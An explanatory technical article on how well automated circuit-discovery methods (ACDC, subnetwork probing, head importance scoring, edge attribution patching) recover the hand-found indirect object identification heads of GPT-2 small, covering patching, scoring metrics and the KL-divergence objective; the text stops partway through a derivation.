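# How well automated circuit discovery recovers the indirect object identification heads of GPT-2 small

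## The task, the 26 heads and how recovery is scored

Circuit discovery is the search for the small group of components in a neural network that produces a particular behaviour. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's outputs by working out what its internal parts compute. Much of the early work on language models was done by hand. A researcher disabled a part, looked at what changed, and chose the next part to disable. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to study GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019. It identified 26 components that the model uses to fill in the missing name in a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The paper named this task indirect object identification, or IOI.

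Researchers have since written programs that look for circuits automatically. Testing these programs requires a known circuit to compare against, and the 26 components became that reference circuit. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) calls IOI the most-replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature, and *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still scores a new method against the same 26.

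### GPT-2 small and the IOI prompts

GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters in 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, for a total of 144, and one feed-forward block, or MLP. Text enters the model as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each head and MLP reads from this stream and adds its output back to it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

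Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, and it computes a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The match between the query and each key sets how much weight that key's position gets, and the head writes the weighted sum of the values into the residual stream. A head "attends to" the word "Mary" when most of the weight falls there. Head 9.6 is head number 6 in layer 9, with both heads and layers counted from 0.

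In the example sentence, "Mary" is the indirect object and the correct answer, while "John" is the subject and occurs twice. Wang and colleagues label the two occurrences S1 and S2, and the final token, "to", where the model makes its prediction, END. They generated such sentences from 15 templates, using 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. Each name, place and object is one token long, so that positions line up across prompts. Each template comes in two orders, "Mary and John" and "John and Mary", so the model can't succeed by always picking the first name or always the second.

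The main measure in "Interpretability in the Wild" is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averages 3.56 and gives the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (e to the power 3.56). The average probability of the correct name is only 49%, though, because about half of the probability goes to words that are neither name. The logit difference ignores those words and compares only the two names.

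Most of the experiments also need a matched prompt on which the task has no answer. Wang and colleagues made these by replacing the names with three different random ones, A, B and C. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) follow the opening "When Alice and Bob went to the store" with a main clause in which a third person, Charlie, hands over the milk. The sentence is still grammatical, but no name repeats, so neither Alice nor Bob is the correct answer. The IOI sentence is called the clean prompt, and its ABC counterpart is called the corrupted prompt. Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from a single template, on which the full model's logit difference is 4.11, so raw logit differences can't be compared directly between the two papers.

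### Activation patching, nodes and edges

A researcher can test any component by activation patching, which uses a clean and a corrupted prompt. An activation is the vector that a component outputs on a given prompt. The researcher first runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores the activations, then runs it on the clean prompt with one component's activation replaced by its stored value. Everything downstream recomputes as usual. The change in the logit difference measures how much that component mattered. For example, head 9.6's output on the clean prompt carries "Mary". Replacing it with the head's output on the Alice, Bob and Charlie prompt removes that information, and the logit difference falls. Patching a head that has no part in the task leaves the logit difference about the same.

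The procedure can also be reversed by patching clean activations into a run on the corrupted prompt. The first direction tests whether the model depends on a component, while the second tests whether restoring that component is enough to recover the answer. The results can differ, most obviously when another component compensates for the one being tested. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used the second direction and showed that the choice of metric and corruption can change which components look important.

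Patching in a corrupted value is one form of ablation, which removes the information a component carries. Two cruder forms set the activation to zero or to an average. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a head's typical output as a constant offset. For their knockouts, they used each head's average output over ABC prompts from the same template. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would have removed too little, because they all repeat a name, and the average would preserve that information. Conmy and colleagues mostly prefer the value from a single corrupted prompt, arguing that zeros and averages push a network into states it never reaches on real text.

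Researchers describe the network as a graph. The nodes are components, here heads and MLPs, and an edge is the contribution that one node's output makes to a later node's input. Every component adds its output to the same residual stream, so the output of head 5.5 reaches head 9.6 both directly and through the layers between them. Each node therefore has edges to nodes in all later layers, not only the next one. A circuit is a subset of the nodes or of the edges. Patching a node replaces its output for all later nodes, while patching an edge replaces it for only one.

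A head reads the residual stream three times, once each to form its queries, keys and values. Changing the query alters what the head looks for, changing the key alters which positions match, and changing the value alters what the head copies once it has found a match. Conmy and colleagues therefore give each head three separate inputs, so an earlier head has three possible edges into a later one. The whole model then has 32,923 edges, of which their version of the reference circuit contains 1,041. The split matters for the hand-found circuit because its heads affect one another through quite specific inputs.

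### The seven classes of head

One way to solve the task is to list the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that the 26 heads implement something close to this, and sort the heads into seven classes by what each does.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" one position forward |
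| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | Attend back to the first "John" and write where it was |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | Attend to the token after the first "John" and write a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the final "to" | Read the signal from the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
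| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | the final "to" | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | the final "to" | Add little normally, and replace the name movers if those are missing |

Information flows roughly from the top of the table to the bottom. When the model reaches the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend directly to the first one. The previous token heads have already copied information about the first "John" to the next word, "went". This changes the keys at "went", so an induction head at the second "John" attends to "went", the word that followed the first "John". Either way, the residual stream at the second "John" then contains the information that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared.

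The S-inhibition heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence. They attend from "to" back to the second "John", pick up the signal through their values, and write into the queries of the name movers. Their output encodes both which name to avoid and which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in S-inhibition outputs from prompts with other names or swapped positions. The resulting logit difference is close to 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one; T is 1 for the original name signal, 0 for a random name and −1 for an inverted one. The position of the repeated name therefore affects the logit difference more than twice as much as its identity does.

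With "John" suppressed, the name movers put most of their attention on "Mary" (0.59 on average) and copy what they attend to. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues fed a range of names directly to each name mover's output matrix. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The two negative name movers instead lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this makes the model less confident and so reduces its loss when it is wrong. McDougall and colleagues have since identified head 10.7 as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of words already in the prompt, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) adopts that label.

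Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output using a technique they named path patching, which replaces a head's output with its ABC value only along direct routes from that head to a chosen target. These routes pass through the residual stream and the MLPs, while every other head is frozen at its clean value. They averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 prompt pairs. With the logits as the target, patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop, which identified the name movers, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 caused a large rise, which identified the negative name movers. Patching into the name movers' queries then identified the four S-inhibition heads. Patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9, and patching into their keys identified 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention patterns are less distinct. Patching into the induction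 heads' keys identified 2.2 and 4.11.

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. To check that they had missed nothing, they knocked out all three name movers at once, and the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Path patching on the damaged model then showed that other heads had taken over the name movers' role. The researchers kept the eight that had an effect above 2% and belonged to no other class, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. The evidence for some of these is thin. For example, removing head 11.9 from a version of the circuit that already lacks the name movers and negative heads lowers the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

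Backup heads make up 8 of the 26 heads on the list, but they do little in the intact model. A method that measures what each head contributes to the normal run could correctly rank them low and still get a lower score for missing them. Some papers also use a shorter list. Seth and colleagues, who compare the top heads of six algorithms with the hand-found classes, name six classes and leave out the negative name movers, which would leave 24 heads to find.

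The 26 heads are only part of the mechanism, although the model keeps 87% of its logit difference when all other heads are ablated. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact for that measurement. In a side experiment, they found that removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first brought the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The original circuit is also more specific than a list of heads. Its nodes are heads at particular token positions, and it contains 1.1% of all such pairs, whereas 26 of the model's 144 heads is 18%. A method that returns head 3.0 gets credit for that head even if it hasn't found the position at which the head matters.

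### Scoring a recovered circuit

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a method selects 30 of the 144 heads, and 20 of them are among the 26 in the reference circuit. The true-positive rate is the share of reference heads that the method found, 20/26 = 0.77. The false-positive rate is the share of the other 144 − 26 = 118 heads that it selected by mistake, 10/118 = 0.08. A perfect method would have a true-positive rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0. If a method picked heads at random, the two rates would be equal on average.

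Most methods have a setting that controls how much they keep, such as a threshold on an importance score or a penalty on circuit size. Suppose that the same method on a looser setting selects 60 heads, 24 of them correct. Its true-positive rate rises to 24/26 = 0.92, but its false-positive rate also rises, to 36/118 = 0.31. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every setting gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUC, is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for one that selects heads at random.

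For a method that ranks all 144 heads, the AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen reference head above a randomly chosen other head. There are 26 × 118 = 3,068 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.9 means that the method orders about 2,760 of them correctly. Methods that yield only a few circuits need a rule for joining the points, and the choice of rule can change the AUC. Conmy and colleagues use a pessimistic rule, a staircase that stays at the lower true-positive rate until the next point. For the two made-up points above, the staircase gives an AUC of 0.81, and straight lines give 0.89.

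The AUC sums over every possible circuit size, but a researcher who wants to study a circuit has to pick one. Suppose two methods rank the 144 heads. Ranking A starts with 20 reference heads, followed by 43 wrong heads and then the last six reference heads. Ranking B starts with ten wrong heads, followed by all 26 reference heads. Both have an AUC of 0.92. Keeping the top ten heads gives ten correct ones from A and none from B, while keeping the top 36 gives 20 correct ones from A and all 26 from B. Which ranking is better therefore depends on the circuit size the researcher wants.

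The problem is worse for edges, because so few of them are in the key. A false-positive rate of 0.1 means about 12 wrong heads, but about 3,200 wrong edges in Conmy and colleagues' graph, roughly three times the number of edges in the key. They report that most of the points on their curves' frontiers come from runs that kept more than 10% of all edges, and they do not expect such large circuits to matter much for circuit discovery.

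Some recent work instead scores a fixed number of top-ranked heads. Zhang and colleagues give precision at K, the share of a method's top K heads that are in the reference circuit, and recall at K, the share of the 26 reference heads that appear in the top K. They report that all of their own method's top ten are reference heads, which gives a precision at 10 of 1.0 and a recall at 10 of 10/26 = 0.38, the highest value possible with ten heads. They also use average precision, the mean of the precision values at each rank where a reference head appears. Non-reference heads lower this score more when they are ranked near the top. Average precision is 0.85 for ranking A above and 0.52 for ranking B, which the AUC does not separate.

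*S^3martCirc* (2026), which proposes a self-supervised discovery method, also compares methods at fixed sizes. It reports the percentage of the IOI circuit that each method recovers within 50, 100, 150 and 200 nodes. GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLPs, fewer than the largest size, so the nodes are presumably finer than whole heads, and the percentages can't be converted into a count out of 26.

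## Methods that search or train: ACDC and subnetwork probing

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) in 2023 to automate the patching that Wang and colleagues did by hand. ACDC runs a patching experiment on every edge in the model's graph and deletes the edges that make little difference. The same paper also adapted an older technique, subnetwork probing, to find circuits. Subnetwork probing gives each head and MLP an adjustable switch, trains all the switches together by gradient descent, and keeps the components whose switches end up on.

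### How ACDC works

ACDC takes a graph of the model, clean prompts with their corrupted counterparts, and a threshold, τ. It first runs the model on the corrupted prompts and stores every activation. The current circuit, H, starts as the full graph, G.

To run a circuit, ACDC feeds the clean prompt to the model but patches every edge outside H with its stored corrupted value. The result is a probability distribution over the next token, which ACDC compares with the full model's distribution using the KL divergence:

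$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H)=\sum_{w}p_G(w)\,\log\frac{p_G(w)}{p_H(w)}$$

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, and ACDC averages the result over the prompts. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The search then goes as follows:

1. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
2. Take the next node v, and go through the edges that enter it.
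3. For each edge u → v, patch that edge as well as all the edges deleted so far, and measure the KL divergence again.
4. If the KL divergence has risen by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise, put it back.
5. When no incoming edges are left to test, move on to the next node.

Step 4 is the whole decision rule. As a formula, ACDC deletes u → v if

$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H\setminus\{u\to v\})-D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau$$

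A made-up model with an input, two heads A and B, and an output has four edges: input → A, input → B, A → output and B → output. On the clean prompt, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1. On the corrupted prompt, it gives each 0.5. Either head alone can nearly produce the clean output, so patching one lowers the probability of "Mary" only to 0.88, while patching both lowers it to 0.5. With τ = 0.05, the search makes four tests.

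| Edge tested | Probability of "Mary" | KL divergence | Rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.002 | Delete |
| A → output | 0.50 | 0.368 | 0.366 | Keep |
| input → B | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0 | Delete |
| input → A | 0.50 | 0.368 | 0.366 | Keep |

The first KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.88) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.12) = 0.002, which is below the threshold, so the search removes B's edge to the output. Patching A → output then removes both heads' information, and the KL divergence rises sharply. The third test changes nothing because B no longer has a route to the output. The finished circuit is input → A → output.

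The third test also shows why ACDC works backwards from the output. By the time it reaches a head, it has already tested all of that head's outgoing edges. If it removed them all, every edge into the head has an effect of exactly zero, and ACDC deletes those too. Some edges that ACDC keeps can also be disconnected from the input. A head with no surviving incoming edges outputs its corrupted value, so Conmy and colleagues could drop these disconnected edges from their IOI circuit without changing its output.

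### How the threshold sets the size of the circuit

In the example, τ = 0.05 leaves two edges. A threshold of 0.001 would leave all four, because patching any one of them raises the KL divergence by 0.002. A threshold of 0.5 would leave none, because losing both heads raises the divergence by less than 0.5. The circuit ACDC returns therefore depends on the threshold, and Conmy and colleagues ran it again for each threshold to get the points on their ROC curves. On IOI, a run with τ = 0.00398 kept 443 of the 32,923 edges. A run with τ = 0.0575 returned a circuit of nine heads, though on a coarser graph that did not split each head's input into query, key and value.

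A higher threshold also lets the circuit diverge further from the model, a trade-off that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes in its own use of ACDC. The threshold limits how much each deletion can raise the KL divergence, but it doesn't limit the total, which is the sum of the changes from all deletions. In the run that kept 443 edges, ACDC deleted 32,480, and each deletion could in principle have added up to 0.00398. The resulting limit of about 129 is far too loose to be useful. Most deletions presumably add almost nothing, and some lower the KL divergence, but only measuring the finished circuit shows how close it is to the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), which still uses this deletion rule for IOI, evaluates its finished circuits on separate test prompts.

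### Why the order of visits matters

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that ACDC evaluates each edge against the circuit left by its earlier deletions, so later decisions depend on earlier ones. If the search in the example had tested A → output before B → output, deleting A's edge would have raised the KL divergence by only 0.002, and ACDC would then have been unable to remove B's edge. The resulting circuit, input → B → output, would be as small as the first and as close to the model. A researcher who ran only one of the two searches would conclude that one head does the task and the other is irrelevant.

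Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer with two heads and one MLP to show that ACDC can miss redundant heads. The MLP computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where x and y are the heads' outputs and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It outputs 1 if either head outputs 1, so it acts as an OR gate. On a prompt where both heads output 1, ACDC deletes the first one it tests and keeps the other. GPT-2 small's name movers and backup name movers are redundant in a similar way, so the order in which ACDC tests them may affect which ones it keeps.

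For each node, Conmy and colleagues test edges from later layers first, and within a layer they go from the highest-numbered head to the lowest. The numbering is arbitrary because heads in a layer run in parallel. The order still affected results on another of their tasks, induction (continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text), where going from lowest to highest worked better. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that reordering the heads within a layer gives different circuits of similar quality. It also describes lowest-to-highest as ACDC's default, the opposite of the order Conmy and colleagues give for most of their experiments. Two groups could therefore run ACDC with the same prompts and threshold and get different IOI heads.

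### Subnetwork probing

Subnetwork probing began as a way to test what a language model has learned about grammar. Probing usually trains a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict, for example, each word's part of speech, but a classifier with enough parameters may learn the task by itself. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) instead looked for a subset of the weights of BERT, an earlier language model, that could do the task with all other weights set to zero and only a simple classifier on top. On named entity recognition, their method scored 88 on the trained model and 31 on a model with reset weights. A standard probe scored 85 and 53, so the probe had learned more of the task by itself.

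Searching for the best subset directly is hopeless. With one switch for each of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLPs, there are about 10^47 possible settings. Gradient descent can't adjust a switch that is only ever on or off either, because there is no slope to follow. Cao and colleagues used a solution from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*. Each switch, or mask, is a random number Z between 0 and 1, and its distribution depends on a trainable parameter θ:

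$$s_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta_i+\varepsilon_i}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z_i=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,s_i-0.1)\big)$$

The noise ε equals ln U − ln(1 − U), where U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the values cluster at the two ends. The second formula stretches this range so that it runs from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Z is therefore often exactly 0 or 1, but it still takes enough values in between for gradient descent to work. With θ = 0 and β = 0.5, Z is exactly 0 in about 23% of draws and exactly 1 in another 23%. Raising θ makes a value of 1 more likely.

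Conmy and colleagues made three changes to turn this into a circuit-discovery method:

- They removed the probe. Only the masks are trainable, and the model's own output layer makes the prediction.
- They replaced the objective. Cao and colleagues trained the masks to predict the correct labels, while Conmy and colleagues trained them to minimise the KL divergence from the full model, as in ACDC.
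- They changed what a mask of 0 means. In the original, it sets weights to zero. In the new version, the masks act on activations, and a component's output becomes Z × (clean activation) + (1 − Z) × (corrupted activation).

The third change makes a mask of 0 equivalent to patching the component with its corrupted value, so both methods remove information in the same way. The loss that the training minimises is then

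$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_U\big[D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_Z)\big]+\lambda R(\theta),\qquad R(\theta)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma\!\left(\theta_i-\beta\log\frac{0.1}{1.1}\right)$$

where H with the subscript Z is the model with its masks applied, and d is the number of masks. The first term is small when the masked model behaves like the full one. Each term in the sum R is the probability that a mask is not zero, so R is the expected share of components that stay at least partly on. The coefficient λ sets the price of keeping a component. In this form, switching off one of 156 components lowers the penalty by at most λ/156, which is 0.064 for λ = 10. A component therefore survives, roughly, if losing it would raise the KL divergence by more than that. In this respect λ does the same job as ACDC's τ, although it applies to whole components and not to edges. On the induction task, Conmy and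 colleagues used 32 values of λ from 0.01 to 250 to get circuits of different sizes.

After training, the masks have to be turned into a definite circuit. Louizos and colleagues remove the randomness by replacing s with σ(θ), which makes the mask 0 if θ is below −2.4, 1 if θ is above 2.4, and a fraction otherwise. Conmy and colleagues round each mask to 0 or 1, and *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) likewise applies a threshold to its trained masks. With a cut-off of 0.5, the circuit consists of the components with θ above zero. Rounding can change the circuit's behaviour, because a head with a mask of 0.6 contributes a blend of clean and corrupted activations during training but only the clean activation in the final circuit. The training loss is therefore a less reliable guide to how the finished circuit behaves when more masks end up between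 0 and 1.

Subnetwork probing trains all its masks together, so it doesn't visit components in sequence, but it still can't reliably recover redundant ones. On the OR-gate model, it found only one of the two heads, since switching off the other lowers the penalty without harming the output. It also kept several nodes that play no part in the OR gate.

Training also gives subnetwork probing more freedom to produce a behaviour the model doesn't have. Conmy and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights of a two-layer model that does the induction task, which destroys the ability. A sound method should then fail to find a circuit that matches the original model's output. All the methods did much worse than on the intact model, but subnetwork probing still made some progress, more when it replaced activations with zeros than with corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues took this as a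 sign that it is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

### Selecting nodes or selecting edges

ACDC deletes edges, while the version of subnetwork probing that Conmy and colleagues used switches nodes on or off. To compare the two methods by edges, they counted every edge between two kept nodes as part of the subnetwork probing circuit.

Subnetwork probing is at a disadvantage on an edge-level test because it selects heads, not edges. Suppose that it selected exactly the 26 reference heads. Of the 325 possible pairs among them, 30 are in the same layer and have no edge between them. The other 295 pairs have three edges each, into the later head's query, key and value, for a total of 885. Many of these edges have no role in the hand-found mechanism. For example, they include three direct edges from previous token head 2.2 to name mover 9.6, although in the account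 by Wang and colleagues the signal from 2.2 reaches the name movers through the induction and S-inhibition heads. A perfect choice of heads would therefore still produce false positives. ACDC, by contrast, can keep the edge into a head's query and delete the edges into its key and value.

An ACDC circuit includes a head if any of that head's edges remain after pruning, so a head with one edge just above the threshold counts as much as one with dozens. Conmy and colleagues also scored both methods at the node level, which they considered fairer to subnetwork probing.

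Later versions put the masks on the edges. The AutoCircuit library's documentation page *Subnetwork probing* describes a version that gives every edge its own mask and blends clean and ablated activations along it. The default objective is still the KL divergence. If the user sets a target circuit size, the penalty applies only to edges beyond that number. The function returns a score for every edge instead of a single rounded circuit, so one training run gives a full ranking. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) also trains edge masks with a KL loss. Edge masks alone had trouble reaching very small circuits, so the method adds a second set of masks on the nodes, which can remove many edges at once.

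### KL divergence or logit difference

Both methods can use other measures of performance. The logit difference is an obvious candidate, since Wang and colleagues used it to find the reference circuit. ACDC would then delete an edge if doing so lowered the logit difference by less than τ.

The logit difference has no upper limit, so a search that maximizes it can go past the full model's value. In the four-edge example, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, for a logit difference of 2.2. A circuit that gave "Mary" 0.99 would have a logit difference of 4.6 and score higher than the model it is supposed to explain. Its KL divergence would be 0.14, so a search based on KL would penalize the change. When Conmy and colleagues searched for IOI circuits with the logit difference, some of the circuits they found, all of them small, had values above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model.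 A search that maximizes the logit difference also deletes any edge that lowers it, including those that carry the output of the negative name movers.

One possible fix is to penalise any distance from the full model's logit difference. Conmy and colleagues found this unstable. If the full model's value is 3.5 and the current circuit's is 5, removing an edge that contributes 1 brings the circuit closer to the target, so the search removes it. If the circuit's value were 3.5, the search would keep the same edge. In an early version of ACDC that maximised the logit difference, the value moved between 1.5 and 5.0 within a single run, so under this penalty, whether an edge was kept would depend heavily on when the search reached it. They also tried keeping any edge whose removal changed the logit difference by more than τ in either direction, but on IOI this did worse than the plain logit difference.

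KL divergence can also keep some heads that each make a small contribution to the same effect when a logit-difference rule would delete them all. Conmy's *Automatic patching for discovering circuits* describes an early prototype that built a circuit up from the output, adding an edge if patching it changed the logit difference by more than a threshold (7% on IOI). Conmy pointed out that if five heads each add 1 to the output and the threshold is 2, this method finds none of them. ACDC with a logit-difference rule has the same weakness. If five heads each contribute 0.44 to a logit difference of 2.2, ACDC with a threshold of 0.5 deletes all five. KL divergence grows slowly at first and then faster as the circuit moves away from the model. Deleting the first head raises it by 0.010 and the second by 0.034, and deleting the third would raise it by 0.066. With τ = 0.05, ACDC therefore keeps three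 of the five heads, and which three depends on the order in which it visits them.

KL divergence also has drawbacks. It covers the whole vocabulary, so a search can keep an edge that affects other words but doesn't help the model choose between "Mary" and "John". The corrupted prompts limit this because they differ from the originals only in the names, and patching an edge that carries the same information on both prompts has no effect. Minimizing KL divergence can also lead a search away from the reference circuit, whose own divergence from the full model is 0.44 in Conmy and colleagues' version. A search can get below that by including edges outside the reference circuit, which the ROC curve counts as mistakes.

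Conmy and colleagues concluded that KL divergence was the least flawed measure they tried, but warned that none was best on every task. On IOI, both ACDC and subnetwork probing recovered the reference edges better with KL divergence than with the logit difference.

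## Methods that score every component in a few passes: head importance, attribution patching and contextual decomposition

ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge it tests, and subnetwork probing needs one for every training step. Other methods score each component, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring ones. Head importance scoring, edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) get their scores from gradients. Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) splits each activation into two parts and tracks one of them through the network, without using gradients.

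The gradient of the logit difference with respect to a head's output has 768 entries, one for each number in that output. Each entry is the rate at which the logit difference would change if that number changed slightly. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust a model's weights, produces the gradients for every activation. Multiplying a gradient by the change that patching would make to the activation estimates the effect of patching without running the patched model.

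### Head importance scoring

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, wanted to make models smaller, not to explain them. They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable, ξ, where 1 leaves the head as it is and 0 removes it. In the encoder of a translation model, removing a single head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of the 96 heads, and for half of those the translations got better. To remove many heads at once, they needed a ranking. They scored each head h by how sensitive the model's loss is to its mask:

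$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

Here Att is the head's output on input x, and L is the loss. The two expressions are equal by the chain rule, because a small change in the mask scales the whole output. The absolute value comes before the average. Without it, a head that raises the loss by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half would score zero. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial for this reason.

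They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT before performance dropped noticeably. Ranking heads by this score also worked better than ranking them by the measured effect of removing each one alone. A gradient score can therefore be a better guide to which heads can be removed together than the single-head ablations it approximates.

Conmy and colleagues adapted the score for circuit discovery in 2023. They replaced the loss with a task metric F, such as the logit difference, and made the mask blend clean and corrupted activations, as in their version of subnetwork probing. The score of a component C over n prompt pairs becomes

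$$I_C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\big(C(x_i)-C(x_i')\big)^{\top}\frac{\partial F(x_i)}{\partial C(x_i)}\right|$$

where x is a clean prompt and x′ is its corrupted counterpart. Suppose that a component outputs just two numbers, (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, and that the gradient is (0.5, −3). The difference is (2, 0), so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The second number has the steeper gradient, but it doesn't change between the prompts and adds nothing. With zero as the baseline, the same component would score |2 × 0.5 − 1 × 3| = 2, mostly because of information that both prompts share.

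The head importance formula works for any component with a gradient. Conmy and colleagues applied it to each head's query, key and value and to each MLP's output, then kept the top k components for every possible k. They counted edges as they did for subnetwork probing, so head importance scoring has the same disadvantage on edge-level tests.

The 2023 version also keeps a step that Michel and colleagues took from earlier pruning work. It divides each score by the ℓ2 norm of the scores in its layer, so the squared scores in each layer add up to 1. If the scores are for whole heads, at least one of the 12 heads in a layer must score 0.29 (1/√12) or more, however little the layer matters to the task.

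On IOI, this could easily rank the wrong heads too high. The reference circuit has no heads in layer 1 and six in layer 10. If those six had equal scores and the rest of layer 10 scored zero, each of the six would end up with 0.41. A head in layer 1 that made up most of its layer's tiny total would rank above all of them. The same step could also help with early heads such as 2.2, which affect the logit difference only through a chain of later heads and may have small raw scores.

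All of these scores describe the intact model. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026), a paper on head pruning, argues that removing heads changes the gradients and representations, so the original scores become outdated. Its method recomputes the scores after every pruning step. On IOI, the backup name movers are an obvious example, because they become more important when the name movers are removed.

### Edge attribution patching

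Attribution patching replaces each activation patching experiment with a gradient estimate. It came out of a project at Anthropic, and Nanda described its general form in *Attribution Patching*. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied it to every edge in the graph and called this edge attribution patching.

The estimate comes from a Taylor expansion. Take one edge, hold everything else about the clean run fixed, and treat the metric L as a function of the vector e that the edge carries. Patching changes e from its clean value to its corrupted value. For a smooth function,

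$$L(e_{\text{corr}})=L(e_{\text{clean}})+(e_{\text{corr}}-e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}+\text{terms of second order and higher}$$

EAP drops the higher-order terms. The predicted effect of patching the edge is then

$$\Delta_e L=(e_{\text{corr}}-e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

The edge's score is the absolute value of this number. EAP computes it over a set of prompt pairs, averages the results, sorts the edges by score and keeps the top k. The estimate is exact if the metric is linear in e and gets worse the more the metric curves between the two values.

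This looks as though it needs a separate gradient for each edge. It doesn't, because the input to a component is the sum of all the edges that enter it. If an edge into component v changes by some small vector, v's input changes by exactly that vector, whichever edge it came from. The gradient with respect to any edge into v is therefore the gradient with respect to v's input:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{u\to v}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}\qquad\text{for every edge } u\to v$$

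GPT-2 small has 445 inputs where an edge can end: three for each of the 144 heads, one for each of the 12 MLPs, and one for the final output. The heads, the MLPs and the token embeddings provide 157 outputs where an edge can start. One backward pass gives all 445 gradients, and two forward passes give the clean and corrupted values of all 157 outputs. Each edge score is the dot product of one output difference and one gradient. If head 5.5's output changes by (−2, 0) and head 5.8's by (0, 0.5), and the gradient at the query input of head 7.3 is (0.5, −3), their edges to that input score −1 and −1.5 before taking absolute values.

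Pairing each input with every earlier output gives 32,491 edges, the same count that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov use for this model. Conmy and colleagues' graph has 32,923 edges, which is 432 more, or three for each of the model's 144 heads. This matches a second kind of edge that Syed and colleagues describe in ACDC's graph, which links the residual stream to a head's query, key and value calculations.

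#### Why KL divergence gives every edge a score of zero

Most of ACDC's best results on IOI came from KL divergence, but EAP can't use it. Let $p_G$ be the full model's probabilities and $p_H$ those of the patched model. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the patched model's logit for token w is

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H)}{\partial\, \text{logit}_H(w)}=p_H(w)-p_G(w)$$

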